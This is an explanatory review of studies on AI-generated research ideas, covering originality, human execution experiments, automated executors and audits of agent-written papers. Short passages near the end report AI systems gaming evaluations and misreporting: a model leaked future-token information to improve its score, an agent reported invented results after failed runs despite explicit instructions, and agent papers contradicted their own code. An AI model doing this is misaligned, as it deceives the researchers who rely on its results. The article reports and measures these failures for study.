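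The task may explain part of the gap. Anyone asked to base a new idea only on six papers will be tempted to connect them, whereas a researcher often starts from a failed experiment or a colleague's question. The researchers tried a more neutral prompt, which slightly reduced the share of connecting ideas for one model and slightly raised it for the other, but it still required an idea based only on the same papers. The human ideas also had an advantage in variety because they came from thousands of teams, while each machine set came from one model.

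### Whether narrower also means worse

The classification records only what kind of idea each one is, and an idea that connects two fields can be excellent. GPT-5.4-mini also rated how precisely each idea identified a bottleneck, from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56, even though 59% of that model's machine learning ideas connected separate lines of work. Nobody tested whether any of the machine ideas worked.

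In the product study, GPT-4's narrower pool of ideas scored higher on purchase intent. The farther a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it, so the areas GPT-4 missed were worse on average, though they could still contain an outstanding idea. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty.

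A narrow range of ideas probably matters little to someone who needs ten, but a great deal to a field in which thousands of people consult similar models. Many groups would test near-copies of the same proposal, and some kinds of idea would rarely be tested. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, 9.1% of the human ideas replaced a component of an existing method, but only 0.9% of the ideas from two of the models did. Mixing models may help less here than it did with products, because when those two models were given the same earlier papers, their ideas resembled each other (similarity 0.83) more than either resembled the human idea (0.72 and 0.78).

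### Overlap with published work

A pool of ideas can be varied and still contain little that is new to the field. Reviewers in the 2024 study scored machine ideas as more novel than human ones, but a reviewer can easily miss an earlier paper that describes the same method in different words. Gupta and Pruthi therefore told 13 experts to assume that each machine-written document had an unacknowledged source and to look for it. The experts examined 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals from the 2024 study's agent and 14 were examples from that study and from the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system.

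The scale ran from 1, for a completely novel document, to 5, for one whose method matched an earlier paper point by point. For high scores, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors whether they agreed. Twelve documents (24%) kept a score of 4 or 5 after this check, or 18 (36%) if unconfirmed claims are included. Two documents scored 1. The agent had been instructed not to copy or build on the papers it retrieved.

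The work won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2025, a leading language processing conference. Its peer reviewers had objected, however, that experts who presume plagiarism tend to find it, and that the study included no human papers for comparison. Gupta and Pruthi replied that people who look for bugs in a program also find more of them, and that others can then check each one. In place of a control group, they used a language model to extract complaints of plagiarism from old peer reviews of human papers at four conferences, and found rates from 0.8% to 6.3%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because those reviewers were not looking for hidden sources, while the 13 experts often spent more than an hour on one document.

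The choice of documents may also have raised the figure. In exploratory work before the main study, Gupta examined ten of the published examples and found substantial overlap in six, and these count towards the 24%. If all six kept their high scores, the other 40 documents contain six confirmed cases, or 15%. That would still be a lot of hidden overlap, and software is unlikely to catch it. Gupta and Pruthi generated 480 proposals, each deliberately reworking one existing paper, and tested detection tools on them, including Turnitin. The tools were not accurate enough unless the source paper was already available to them.

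People restate earlier work too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared 1,136 human papers on automated research with equally large sets of machine proposals, and the human papers repeated an earlier paper's approach or research plan many times more often. *IdeaTaste* points out that this does not show the machine proposals were more original, because research groups often continue their own projects. Such a group would normally cite its earlier paper, whereas the documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study gave no credit to their sources. Beel (2025), commenting on a *Nature* article about the AI Scientist, reports that some researchers fear plagiarism while others see only incremental overlap.

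### Rediscovery or copying

A generated idea can closely match an existing paper without being copied from it. In their 2026 experiments, Si and colleagues noticed several ideas that closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. For example, Claude-4.5-Sonnet proposed rewarding a model for answers that differ from its other answers to the same problem. Claude-4.5-Opus proposed blending the two or three preceding word fragments into the current one before each attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another.

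A model cannot have copied the published version of a paper that appeared after its training data ends, but drafts, talks and code often circulate earlier. The paper and the model's proposal may also both draw on the same older work. Networks that blend neighboring word fragments, for instance, existed years before. Si and colleagues did not assess novelty, so their examples show that models can produce ideas that researchers currently find worth publishing, but not how often or how they do so. Copying is more plausible for the agent in Gupta and Pruthi's study, which had retrieved papers in its prompt.

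Whether an idea is original matters for credit, and there is no settled rule for assigning it. Northwestern University (2026) describes a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that weighs several definitions of plagiarism for research writing with AI. Originality matters much less for effectiveness, since a method published last month can improve a training run as much as a new one.

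## What happened when researchers carried out human and machine ideas

The 2024 expert study could not show whether any of its ideas worked, because nobody had tried them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then organised a second experiment, in which researchers turned 43 of those ideas into finished projects, 19 from people and 24 from the ideation agent. ICLR published the results in 2026 as *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Before execution, these machine ideas had scored well above the human ones. Afterwards, the human ideas had the higher average on every measure, though with 43 projects their lead could be due to chance.

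### How the experiment worked

Si and colleagues recruited 66 executors with research experience. Each executor named preferred topics from the seven in the 2024 study and received a random idea on one of them. The executors did not learn whether a person or a model had written their idea. Random assignment kept the most attractive ideas from dominating the experiment, as they would have if the executors had chosen for themselves.

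Each executor had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a paper of at least four pages. Executors earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and the study covered computing costs. The 43 people who finished spent 103 hours on average.

The executors were not allowed to substantially change the method. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets or the baselines, but they had to list every change, and the researchers checked the lists. Without these rules, a good executor could have quietly swapped a weak idea for a better one. One proposal was so vague that its executor had to invent parts of the method, so the researchers stopped that project.

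Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews, about four per project. They had both the paper and the code, and spent an average of 52 minutes on each review. They scored novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, much as reviewers had for the proposals. They also scored soundness, meaning whether the method and experiments were technically correct.

Two further scores served as controls. At the end of the form, reviewers read an outline of the original idea and rated how faithfully the project followed it. The averages were 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for machine ideas, where 6 means that the core idea is intact but some details differ noticeably. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. Reviewers can overlook bugs, but these scores don't suggest that the machine ideas had worse code.

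The researchers preregistered the design and hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They predicted that human and machine ideas would receive different scores after execution.

### The scores before and after

In the table, each idea's score is the average of its reviews, and each group's score is the average over its ideas.

| | Human, before | Human, after | Change | Machine, before | Machine, after | Change |
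|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Reviewers used the effectiveness score to predict results before execution and to rate the actual results afterwards. In the later ratings, 3 meant a method was about as good as the baselines, 5 meant mixed results and 6 meant noticeable improvements in some settings. Reviewers had expected the average machine idea to bring noticeable improvements, but the results fell about halfway between matching the baselines and mixed. The human ideas did not do very well either, but reviewers had expected roughly that. Neither group's average overall score came near the conference threshold of 6.

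The overall score of the human ideas fell although their other scores hardly changed, possibly because a finished paper has to meet standards that do not apply to a proposal, such as adequate baselines and proper analysis. The second panel may also have been stricter, since it overlapped only partly with the first. A stricter panel would lower the scores of both groups, so the difference between the two drops is more trustworthy than either drop alone.

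### Why only some of the comparisons are significant

Si and colleagues compared the finished projects in two ways. When they treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score (p = 0.01 for each), but not on novelty. When they treated each of the 43 ideas as one data point, no difference was significant (p-values from 0.18 to 0.59).

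Treating each idea, rather than each review, as one data point is the safer choice, as it was in the 2024 study. If a method fails, all four of its reviewers read the same disappointing results and will probably mark it down, so counting reviews treats one failure as four independent pieces of evidence. To learn about human and machine ideas in general, researchers need more ideas, and extra reviews of the same ones help only a little.

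The two analyses also used different tests. The one that counted reviews was one-sided, testing only for a human lead, while the one that counted ideas was two-sided. This difference matters less, because a one-sided test on the 43 ideas would halve the p-values and the lowest would still be about 0.09. The reported p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 1.2 points for the human lead in the overall score. The preregistered prediction therefore remains unconfirmed, and an experiment would need about 100 projects to have a good chance of confirming a lead of the observed size, 0.56 points.

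The difference in drops, by contrast, is significant on all four measures even when each idea counts once, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation in quality between ideas. This works only if ideas that scored well before execution also tend to score well afterwards, as the formula for the variance shows:

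variance of the change = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

If scores vary equally before and after execution, the change in score is less noisy than the later score only when the correlation between earlier and later scores is above 0.5. The highest correlation in either group was 0.21, so subtracting the earlier scores probably added noise.

The test still gives a clear result because it measures a larger difference, the gap between the two drops in score. This gap equals the machine ideas' lead before execution plus the human ideas' lead afterwards. For the overall score, it is 0.79 + 0.56 = 1.35 points. For novelty, it is 0.87 + 0.17 = 1.04 points, most of which comes from the machine ideas' lead before execution. The experiment is good evidence that the machine ideas lost their initial lead, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better after execution.

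### One idea from proposal to verdict

The paper's appendix prints eight randomly selected projects in full. One machine idea, Differential Confidence Mapping, addresses language models' tendency to often give wrong answers with high confidence. The agent proposed writing variants of many questions and prompting a model to choose the question in each pair that it was more confident about. A program would combine the choices into a map, and a new question's position on it would determine how to correct the model's stated confidence. Reviewers of the proposal gave it 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

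The executor built the system around GPT-4o and used another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write the variants. The proposal did not give a formula for the correction, so the executor chose one:

corrected confidence = stated confidence − e^(−α × d)

Here d is the distance on the map between the new question and the nearest known one, and α is a constant the executor tuned. A standard statistical adjustment then turned the result into a probability. The executor compared the method with two simpler ones. One applied only the statistical adjustment, and the other asked GPT-4o the same question several times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence.

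| | Accuracy | Calibration error (lower is better) | Selective answering (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical adjustment only | 0.814 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Repeated questions | 0.818 | 0.019 | 0.7 |
| Differential Confidence Mapping, α = 1,100 | 0.814 | 0.006 | 0.8 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Selective answering measures how accurate the model is when it may skip the questions it is least sure of. The new method was ahead only on selective answering, and with α at 1,000 it scored 0.6, lower than simply repeating the question. Reviewers gave the finished project 2.3 both for effectiveness and overall, although its novelty score rose slightly to 6.3.

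The low scores may be partly due to the executor's formula. With α at 1,100, a question only 0.01 away from its nearest neighbor on the map loses less than 0.00002 of its confidence, so the correction probably left most answers as they were. The formula also ignores how confident GPT-4o was about the neighboring question, which was the point of making the map. Another executor might have chosen a formula that gave the idea a better chance. *IdeaScientist* criticizes execution studies in general for mixing the quality of an idea with the skill of whoever carries it out. Random assignment balances such differences across groups on average, but a single idea's score can still depend on who executed it.

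One of the human ideas did much better than reviewers had expected. Its author proposed using several copies of a language model to make a chatbot behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy detects questions about the forbidden topic, and another deflects them. In the experiments, this cut the accuracy of a small Llama model on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks from 49.5% to 24.6%, about the level of guessing. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%.

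The table shows how the scores of all eight projects changed.

| Idea | Source | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a chatbot act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge | Human | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 |
| Reuse solved sub-problems in mathematics | Human | 3.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 3.0 |
| Compare answers across languages and abstain if they disagree | Human | 5.0 → 5.8 | 6.5 → 4.0 |
| Drop irrelevant passages while summarising long texts | Machine | 5.0 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 5.0 |
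| Differential Confidence Mapping | Machine | 5.0 → 2.3 | 5.3 → 2.3 |
| Imagine possible attacks before answering a request | Machine | 5.0 → 6.5 | 5.0 → 4.8 |
| Use analogies to reduce social bias | Machine | 6.0 → 4.5 | 6.0 → 4.0 |
| Mask harmful words in a request | Machine | 5.5 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 4.5 |

Some ideas scored higher after they were carried out and others scored lower. In this small sample, human and machine ideas ended with almost the same average overall score, 4.1. Reviewers could not easily have predicted some results from the proposals. The masking idea, for example, made a weak model, Vicuna, much less likely to answer harmful requests, but GPT-4o could often guess the hidden words, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0% to as much as 13%.

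### Possible reasons for the larger drop

Si and colleagues counted the changes that executors made to the experiments, which might have damaged the machine ideas. They found 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per machine idea, none of which altered the proposed method. Executors of human ideas more often had to write missing prompt wording, while executors of machine ideas more often had to replace datasets or ways of measuring success. For example, one machine proposal on adapting answers to different cultures called for two datasets that lacked the necessary information about speakers.

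Executors also dropped a planned study with human participants from six machine ideas, because recruiting experts or native speakers would have cost too much. No human idea had this problem. A reviewer of the proposal on cultural adaptation had said that its study with native speakers could be a major contribution. The executor used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that this made it hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

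This kind of loss does not explain the result. With the six ideas excluded, the remaining 18 machine ideas fell by an average of 2.01 points overall, compared with 1.98 for all 24, and the difference from the human ideas remains significant on all four measures. The six ideas do show that reviewers can credit a proposal for an ambitious experiment that its executor lacks the resources to run.

Si and colleagues put more weight on how the reviews changed. They sorted the reviewers' comments by subject and found that reviewers of proposals often assumed the idea would work. One reviewer called the outcome of a machine idea "pretty hard to predict" and would have accepted the paper if the experiments went well. Reviewers of finished projects nearly always discussed the results. They also noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and methods that worked only in narrow settings, which had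 received little attention at the proposal stage. One wrote that a machine idea for more empathetic answers did "not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach".

This explains why scores can fall once results exist, but human ideas went through the same change in reviewing and their scores fell much less. Something about the machine proposals must have led reviewers to expect more from them. Their greater length and detailed plans may have made them look more complete, or reviewers may have given unusual methods the benefit of the doubt. The experiment did not test either explanation.

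The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because the methods had not changed. Reviewers of the finished projects could count anything published before December 2024 as earlier work, so they had more literature to compare the projects with. They also spent longer on each review. Disappointment with the results may also have affected their other scores. Across the 43 projects, changes in the novelty score correlated with changes in the overall score at 0.81.

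### Whether the machine ideas started too high

Part of the drop could be regression to the mean. Ideas that scored high on paper because they happened to get generous reviewers would tend to score lower with new reviewers, even if nothing else had changed. Random assignment should limit this effect, since nobody picked the ideas for their scores. But a random sample can still have unusually high scores by chance, so the table compares the executed ideas with the full groups of ideas, using the figures Si and colleagues reported in 2024. They do not specify whether the executed machine ideas came from the agent's own selection or from the hand-picked group, so the table shows both.

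| Average score before execution | Human, all 49 | Human, 19 executed | Machine, agent's 49 | Machine, hand-picked 49 | Machine, 24 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 4.91 | 5.62 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 4.40 | 5.18 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.00 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.60 | 4.83 | 5.32 | 5.38 |

The executed machine ideas had scored about half a point higher on expected effectiveness than the full groups of machine ideas, and the executed human ideas had scored about a quarter of a point lower than the full group of human ideas. The difference for machine ideas is more than two standard errors, so it would be unusual in a random draw. The executors' choice of topics or the pattern of dropouts may have contributed.

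If all of these deviations were luck, the full-group averages are the right starting points. The difference between the two drops in effectiveness then shrinks from 1.83 points to between 1.04 and 1.13, depending on the machine group. For the overall score it shrinks from 1.35 to between 0.70 and 1.19, and for novelty it hardly changes. Regression to the mean could therefore account for at most about 40% of the effectiveness result. The share would be smaller if some of the executed ideas really were better than average, which they may have been.

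### How well the first scores predicted the later ones

A laboratory that chooses projects by scoring the ideas beforehand needs those scores to predict which projects will do well. In this experiment, an idea's score before execution hardly predicted its score afterwards. The table gives the correlation between the two scores on each measure.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
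|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Machine ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

The machine ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to disappoint them later, but with only 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.32 can easily arise by chance. For the machine ideas' overall scores, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a modest positive relationship is still possible.

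Noise in the first reviews also limits how high these correlations could be. In the 2024 study, only about a fifth of the variation in an average of three overall scores came from differences between the ideas. Even if quality on paper carried over perfectly to the finished projects and the later reviews contained no noise, the expected correlation would be at most √0.2, or about 0.45. The low correlations may partly reflect how few people read each proposal.

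### How far the result reaches

All 43 ideas concerned prompting, and the machine ideas came from one agent built on a model from mid-2024. The result may not hold for newer models or for ideas that require training a network or collecting data on a large scale. The stricter selection of machine ideas in the 2024 study should have favored them, so it cannot explain why they lost their lead.

Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague, and the other 22 gave personal reasons. Personal reasons can still depend on the idea, since someone with a dull or failing project may find it easier to stop. If this happened more often in one group, the finished projects in that group would look better than the ideas it started with.

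The executors of human ideas worked an average of 113 hours, compared with 94 for machine ideas. The extra work may have improved the human projects, but the ideas may also have affected the hours, because a method that clearly fails leaves less to do. The executors of machine ideas were more experienced. Half of them had published at least 11 papers, compared with five in the human-idea group, and they reported knowing their topics slightly better.

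Two of the eight printed papers name the source of the idea in their acknowledgements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one and a researcher in the other, which raises a small question about the blinding. The executors did not know the source when they received their ideas, so they may have added these lines after the reviews. If the lines were already there, the reviewers of those two projects could have known where the ideas came from.

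The rule against changing the method makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the experiment unlike ordinary research. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how eight real projects developed and found that researchers revised their ideas in response to particular results or papers. They argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. An executor who may not revise the method can only test the first version, so the experiment does not show whether machine ideas are worse starting points for a researcher who is free to improve them.

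Li and Chen also give more recent evidence that a well-written proposal can mislead. They collected 26 pairs, each containing an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. A judge given only the text preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent such mistakes.

In *IdeaTaste*, blind reviewers rated machine proposals 20 points below human papers from 2026 on expected success, but only 4 points below on presentation. In the 2024 study, by contrast, reviewers expected the machine ideas to work at least as well as the human ones. The *IdeaTaste* comparison is less even, though, because its human ideas came from finished papers and had probably already survived some testing. Its reviewers also flagged 86% of the machine proposals as written by AI, compared with 39% of the human ones, so many reviewers may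 have guessed the source.

The direct way to check the result would be to have people carry out new human and machine ideas, but neither of these 2026 studies did so. Such a check is difficult because it takes so much money and work. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, 43 finished projects and their reviews come to about $123,000, before computing costs, and about 4,400 hours of executors' work.

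## Automated testing: ideas that run and ideas that improve results

Using software to execute ideas avoids the cost of human executors. For their 2026 experiments on training language models, Si and colleagues built an automated executor, which turns a batch of written ideas into code, runs the experiments in parallel and returns the scores. The main experiment in the work, published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, covered almost 4,000 ideas from three models, enough to examine separately whether an idea runs and whether it improves the result.

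### From idea to score

An idea passes through five steps:

1. A language model receives the idea and the baseline program and drafts ten code changes in parallel. Each draft is a list of lines to remove and lines to add.
2. If a draft does not fit the baseline program, for example because it refers to a line that isn't there, the model sees the error message and revises the draft, at most twice.
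3. The system takes the first draft that fits and uploads the changed program.
4. A scheduler checks for new programs at regular intervals and prepares a job with the computing resources each one needs.
5. When enough graphics processors (GPUs) are free, a worker runs the experiment and stores the score with the idea, the code and the logs. If the program crashes, the worker stops and the idea gets no score.

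The repair in step 2 only makes the change fit into the file. The program can still crash during training, and there is no retry if it does. None of the steps checks whether the code does what the idea describes.

The worker measures the score itself, so a model cannot make one up, but it can still cheat. Several times during early development, a model changed the network so that information about upcoming word fragments leaked into the network's predictions. Si and colleagues then froze the evaluation settings and had the network predict one fragment at a time in the final test.

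### The two tasks

The first task is to train a small language model from scratch in 25 minutes (baseline loss 3.255). The second is to take Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights that can already do some mathematics, and train it further on problems from the MATH dataset.

The baseline method for the second task is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model being trained writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A method's score is the highest accuracy it reaches on separate validation problems within a fixed training time, and the baseline scores 48.0%. For both tasks, the models generating ideas could propose anything from a different learning rate to a new algorithm.

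### Most ideas ran, but the average new algorithm made results worse

In a first test, Claude-4.5-Opus, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas per task and wrote the code for them. In the best case, more than 90% of the ideas produced a valid score. The best of the 50 also beat the baseline. Sonnet's best idea scored 60.4% in mathematics, and Opus's reached a loss of 3.237 on the language-model task.

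The larger sample comes from a ten-round search, with 500 ideas per model in mathematics and 800 on the language-model task. A language model sorted the ideas into changes to settings and algorithmic ideas, which need new code.

| Mathematics (baseline 48.0%, higher is better) | Share algorithmic | Settings, average | Settings, best | Algorithmic, average | Algorithmic, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
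| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 58.9% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 96.3% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |

| Language model (baseline 3.255, lower is better) | Share algorithmic | Settings, average | Settings, best | Algorithmic, average | Algorithmic, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
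| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 68.7% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 91.3% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For every model on both tasks, the average completed algorithmic idea did worse than the unmodified program, while the best one did much better. The averages were low even though the models were repeatedly told during the search which earlier ideas had worked.

A few very high losses can raise the average considerably. A language model that has learned nothing has a loss of about 10.8 here. If nine in ten of GPT-5's algorithmic ideas had reached 3.3 and the rest had stayed at 9.2, the average would be about 3.89, as in the table. The typical idea may therefore have been only slightly harmful. The table also does not show what share of the ideas beat the baseline, which would be more useful than the average for deciding whether to test one.

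The scores sometimes reflect more than the idea described. One of Sonnet's proposals, which scored 64.0%, adjusts the difficulty of the practice problems during training. It also includes an instruction to the programmer to keep "the proven hyper-parameters" from earlier rounds, which probably account for some of the gain.

In less constrained research, too, agents are better at running experiments than at making progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) concludes from two case studies that agents can do the engineering but struggle with other parts of research, such as abandoning dead ends and judging what is worth publishing.

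### Completion depends on who writes the code

Of Sonnet's 50 mathematics ideas, 42 (84%) ran to completion when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 21 (42%) did when GPT-5 wrote it. So at least 21 of the ideas that failed with GPT-5 were possible to run. The gap on the language-model task was smaller, 90% against 78%, and could be chance with only 50 ideas.

GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than the two Claude models did of theirs, so it may have been worse at coding in this system. Sonnet may also describe its ideas in a way that suits how it codes. Either way, the 42% completion rate alone would have made Sonnet's ideas look impractical.

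Si and colleagues also used one executor for all models, which makes the comparison fairer. When GPT-5 wrote all the code, the best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, reached a loss of 3.238, almost the same as the best of 50 from Opus when Opus wrote its own code. But a shared executor can still favor a model whose ideas it can implement more easily.

### What to do with the ideas that failed

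Averaging the scores of completed ideas is fair only if failure to run is unrelated to an idea's quality. Si and colleagues found that most code errors came from ideas that required complicated changes or software the system did not have. For example, one of Opus's ideas limited how far training could shift the model's answers, with tighter limits near the start of each answer. It ran and scored 59.8%. A more elaborate proposal that also set different limits for different groups of answers failed to run.

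The size of the error follows from a short formula:

average of completed ideas = average of all ideas + r × σ × √((1 − p) / p)

Here p is the completion rate, σ is the spread in quality, and r is the correlation between an idea's quality and whether it completes. Suppose σ is 5 points and r is −0.2, so better ideas are slightly more likely to crash. The average quality measured would be 0.3 points too low with an executor that completes 90% of the ideas, and 1 point too low with one that completes half. The same set of ideas would therefore seem better or worse depending on which executor tested it. If the ideas that crash are mostly bad ones, r is positive and the average is too high. Nobody can calculate r from the completed ideas alone, but rerunning the failed ones with a stronger executor would help estimate it.

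Giving every failure a score of zero avoids dropping ideas, but it creates a different problem. In mathematics, a score of zero puts a program with a typing error on the same level as a model that gets every answer wrong. The average score then becomes

average score = completion rate × average score of completed ideas

and the completion rate can easily dominate. On the language-model task, Si and colleagues used 1 divided by the loss as the score when they trained a model to propose ideas. The unchanged program scores 0.307 on this scale, and the best recipe in the whole study, with a loss of 3.141, scores 0.318. If that recipe crashed more than about 3.5% of the time, it would be worth less on average than changing nothing. In mathematics the scale is more forgiving, and the best recipe could fail 30% of the time and still come out ahead.

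If an idea crashes when a laboratory tests it, the laboratory keeps its old program and loses some time. For the laboratory, a gain of zero over the baseline describes that failure better than a score of zero. Ning and colleagues' 10% penalty for a crash lies between the two. The choice matters less if a study also reports what share of all proposals beat the baseline, because a crash then counts as an idea that did not help.

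Comparisons between whole research systems also depend on how unfinished work is scored. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three systems on twelve topics and gives a system zero for any topic on which it doesn't finish a paper. The scores were 52.0, 48.2 and 24.8. The lowest score could come from twelve weak papers, or from six decent papers and six that were never finished.

Recording why something failed also helps. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which asks agents to find the laws of simulated worlds, distinguishes between wrong answers, answers the grading software could not read, and runs that stopped for technical reasons. All three appear in the results, but only the wrong answers count as evidence about the agent's scientific reasoning.

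### Search guided by results

The search behind the two tables works in rounds. In the first, the model generates a full batch of ideas, 50 in mathematics and 80 on the language-model task. In later rounds, part of the batch is new variants combining the strengths of ideas that beat the baseline. For the rest, the model gets a random sample of earlier ideas and must generate something completely different. Variants start at half the batch, and their share then grows.

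| | Baseline | Best of the search | Best human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Language model, minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

Sonnet's winning recipe in mathematics removed two of GRPO's corrections and added careful tuning. One of those corrections limits how far a single update can move the model. On the language-model task, Opus combined several changes to the network with tuning and a running average of the weights.

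The human entries come from very different competitions. The 68.8% is the best result from students in a Stanford course who had the same task and training time. Sonnet's lead of 0.6 points is small, especially since its score is the highest of 500 on the same validation problems. The 2.1 minutes is the nanoGPT speedrun record as of December 2025, which competitors reached by building on one another's records. The machine recipe takes more than nine times as long.

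GPT-5 found clearly better recipes when its search used earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas without feedback and kept the best. But GPT-5 and Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Opus kept finding better recipes with more rounds of search.

### Why training on the scores led to easy ideas

Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which, unlike the search, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely. They had a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, propose 256 ideas per round in mathematics and 128 on the language-model task. The executor tested each idea, and failures scored zero.

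The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in mathematics over 40 rounds and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the language-model task over 68 rounds. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear trend.

The average could have risen without the ideas getting better. If the completed ideas in mathematics had an accuracy of 45% throughout, a rise in the completion rate from 56% to 76% would explain the whole increase. Si and colleagues report the other increase as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these figures are 1 divided by the average scores, which include zeros for crashed programs. The same increase would appear if every completed run had matched the baseline and the completion rate had risen from 63% to 80%.

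The model's proposals support the same conclusion. Versions of two ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals for the language-model task in the first batch and 119 of 128 in the last. One idea replaces RMSNorm, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside the network, with the similar LayerNorm. The other is the running average of weights. Both are easy to program and rarely go wrong. The last batch therefore contained at most eleven different ideas, which left few chances of finding an unusually good one.

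The model also wrote less and less reasoning before each proposal. In the first 20 rounds, ideas with the longest reasoning completed less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which crashed more often, so training discouraged long reasoning.

As remedies, they tried showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding longer output and penalising similarity to the previous round's ideas. None brought a clear gain early on, and they stopped these runs. The reward may be part of the problem, since it penalises a crash heavily and adds little for a breakthrough.

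### Code that runs but does not test the idea

A crash is easier to notice than an experiment that runs without testing its idea. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of an early research system, describes twelve ideas, five of which never ran because of coding errors. Another experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting, from 2 to 5, but the program kept it at 2 throughout. A simple completion rate would count that experiment as a success because it ran and produced numbers, even though it could not compare the four values.

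Later systems made similar errors. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* describes a paper by AI Scientist-v2, the successor, that claimed to use standard software for simulating particle collisions. The code actually fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself.

A program that doesn't implement an idea faithfully can make the idea look better or worse than it is. If the code leaves out the new part, it scores about the same as the baseline, and a good idea appears useless. If the code contains some other improvement, the idea gets credit for it.

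### Results that agents made up

Si and colleagues' executor takes its scores directly from the experiment. In many other systems, an agent runs the experiments and then writes the paper, so it can report results it never obtained. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. According to the logs, the agent often generated plausible numbers after an experiment had failed to run, even when its instructions explicitly forbade it. One reviewer became suspicious because one of the agent's papers reported a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5.

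These agents are now old, and ten tasks is a small sample, but four audits from 2026 give more recent rates. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 papers by three agents with the code and results behind them. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) checked 75 papers from five systems. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 sets of code and results made by agents. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems chosen by scientists, and a model judged the papers' integrity.

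| | What counts as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Paper contradicts the code or results | Codex 5%, Claude Code 31%, Kimi Code 77% |
| Meng and colleagues | Paper describes a different method from the code | 7%, 20%, 67%, 67% and 80% for the five systems |
| *Beyond the Text* | Claims do not match the code | 29% |
| Lee and colleagues | Any integrity criterion fails | GPT-6 Astra 27%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60%, Claude Opus 5.5 73%, six others 100% |

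The rates can't be compared across rows, but they differ widely within rows. All five systems that Meng and colleagues tested used the same language model, so the software around the model must matter a great deal. The best result, 7%, came from their own system, which they designed to pass this kind of check. AI Scientist-v2 had one of the two 67% results, and Meng and colleagues warn that this partly reflects its poor fit with their tasks.

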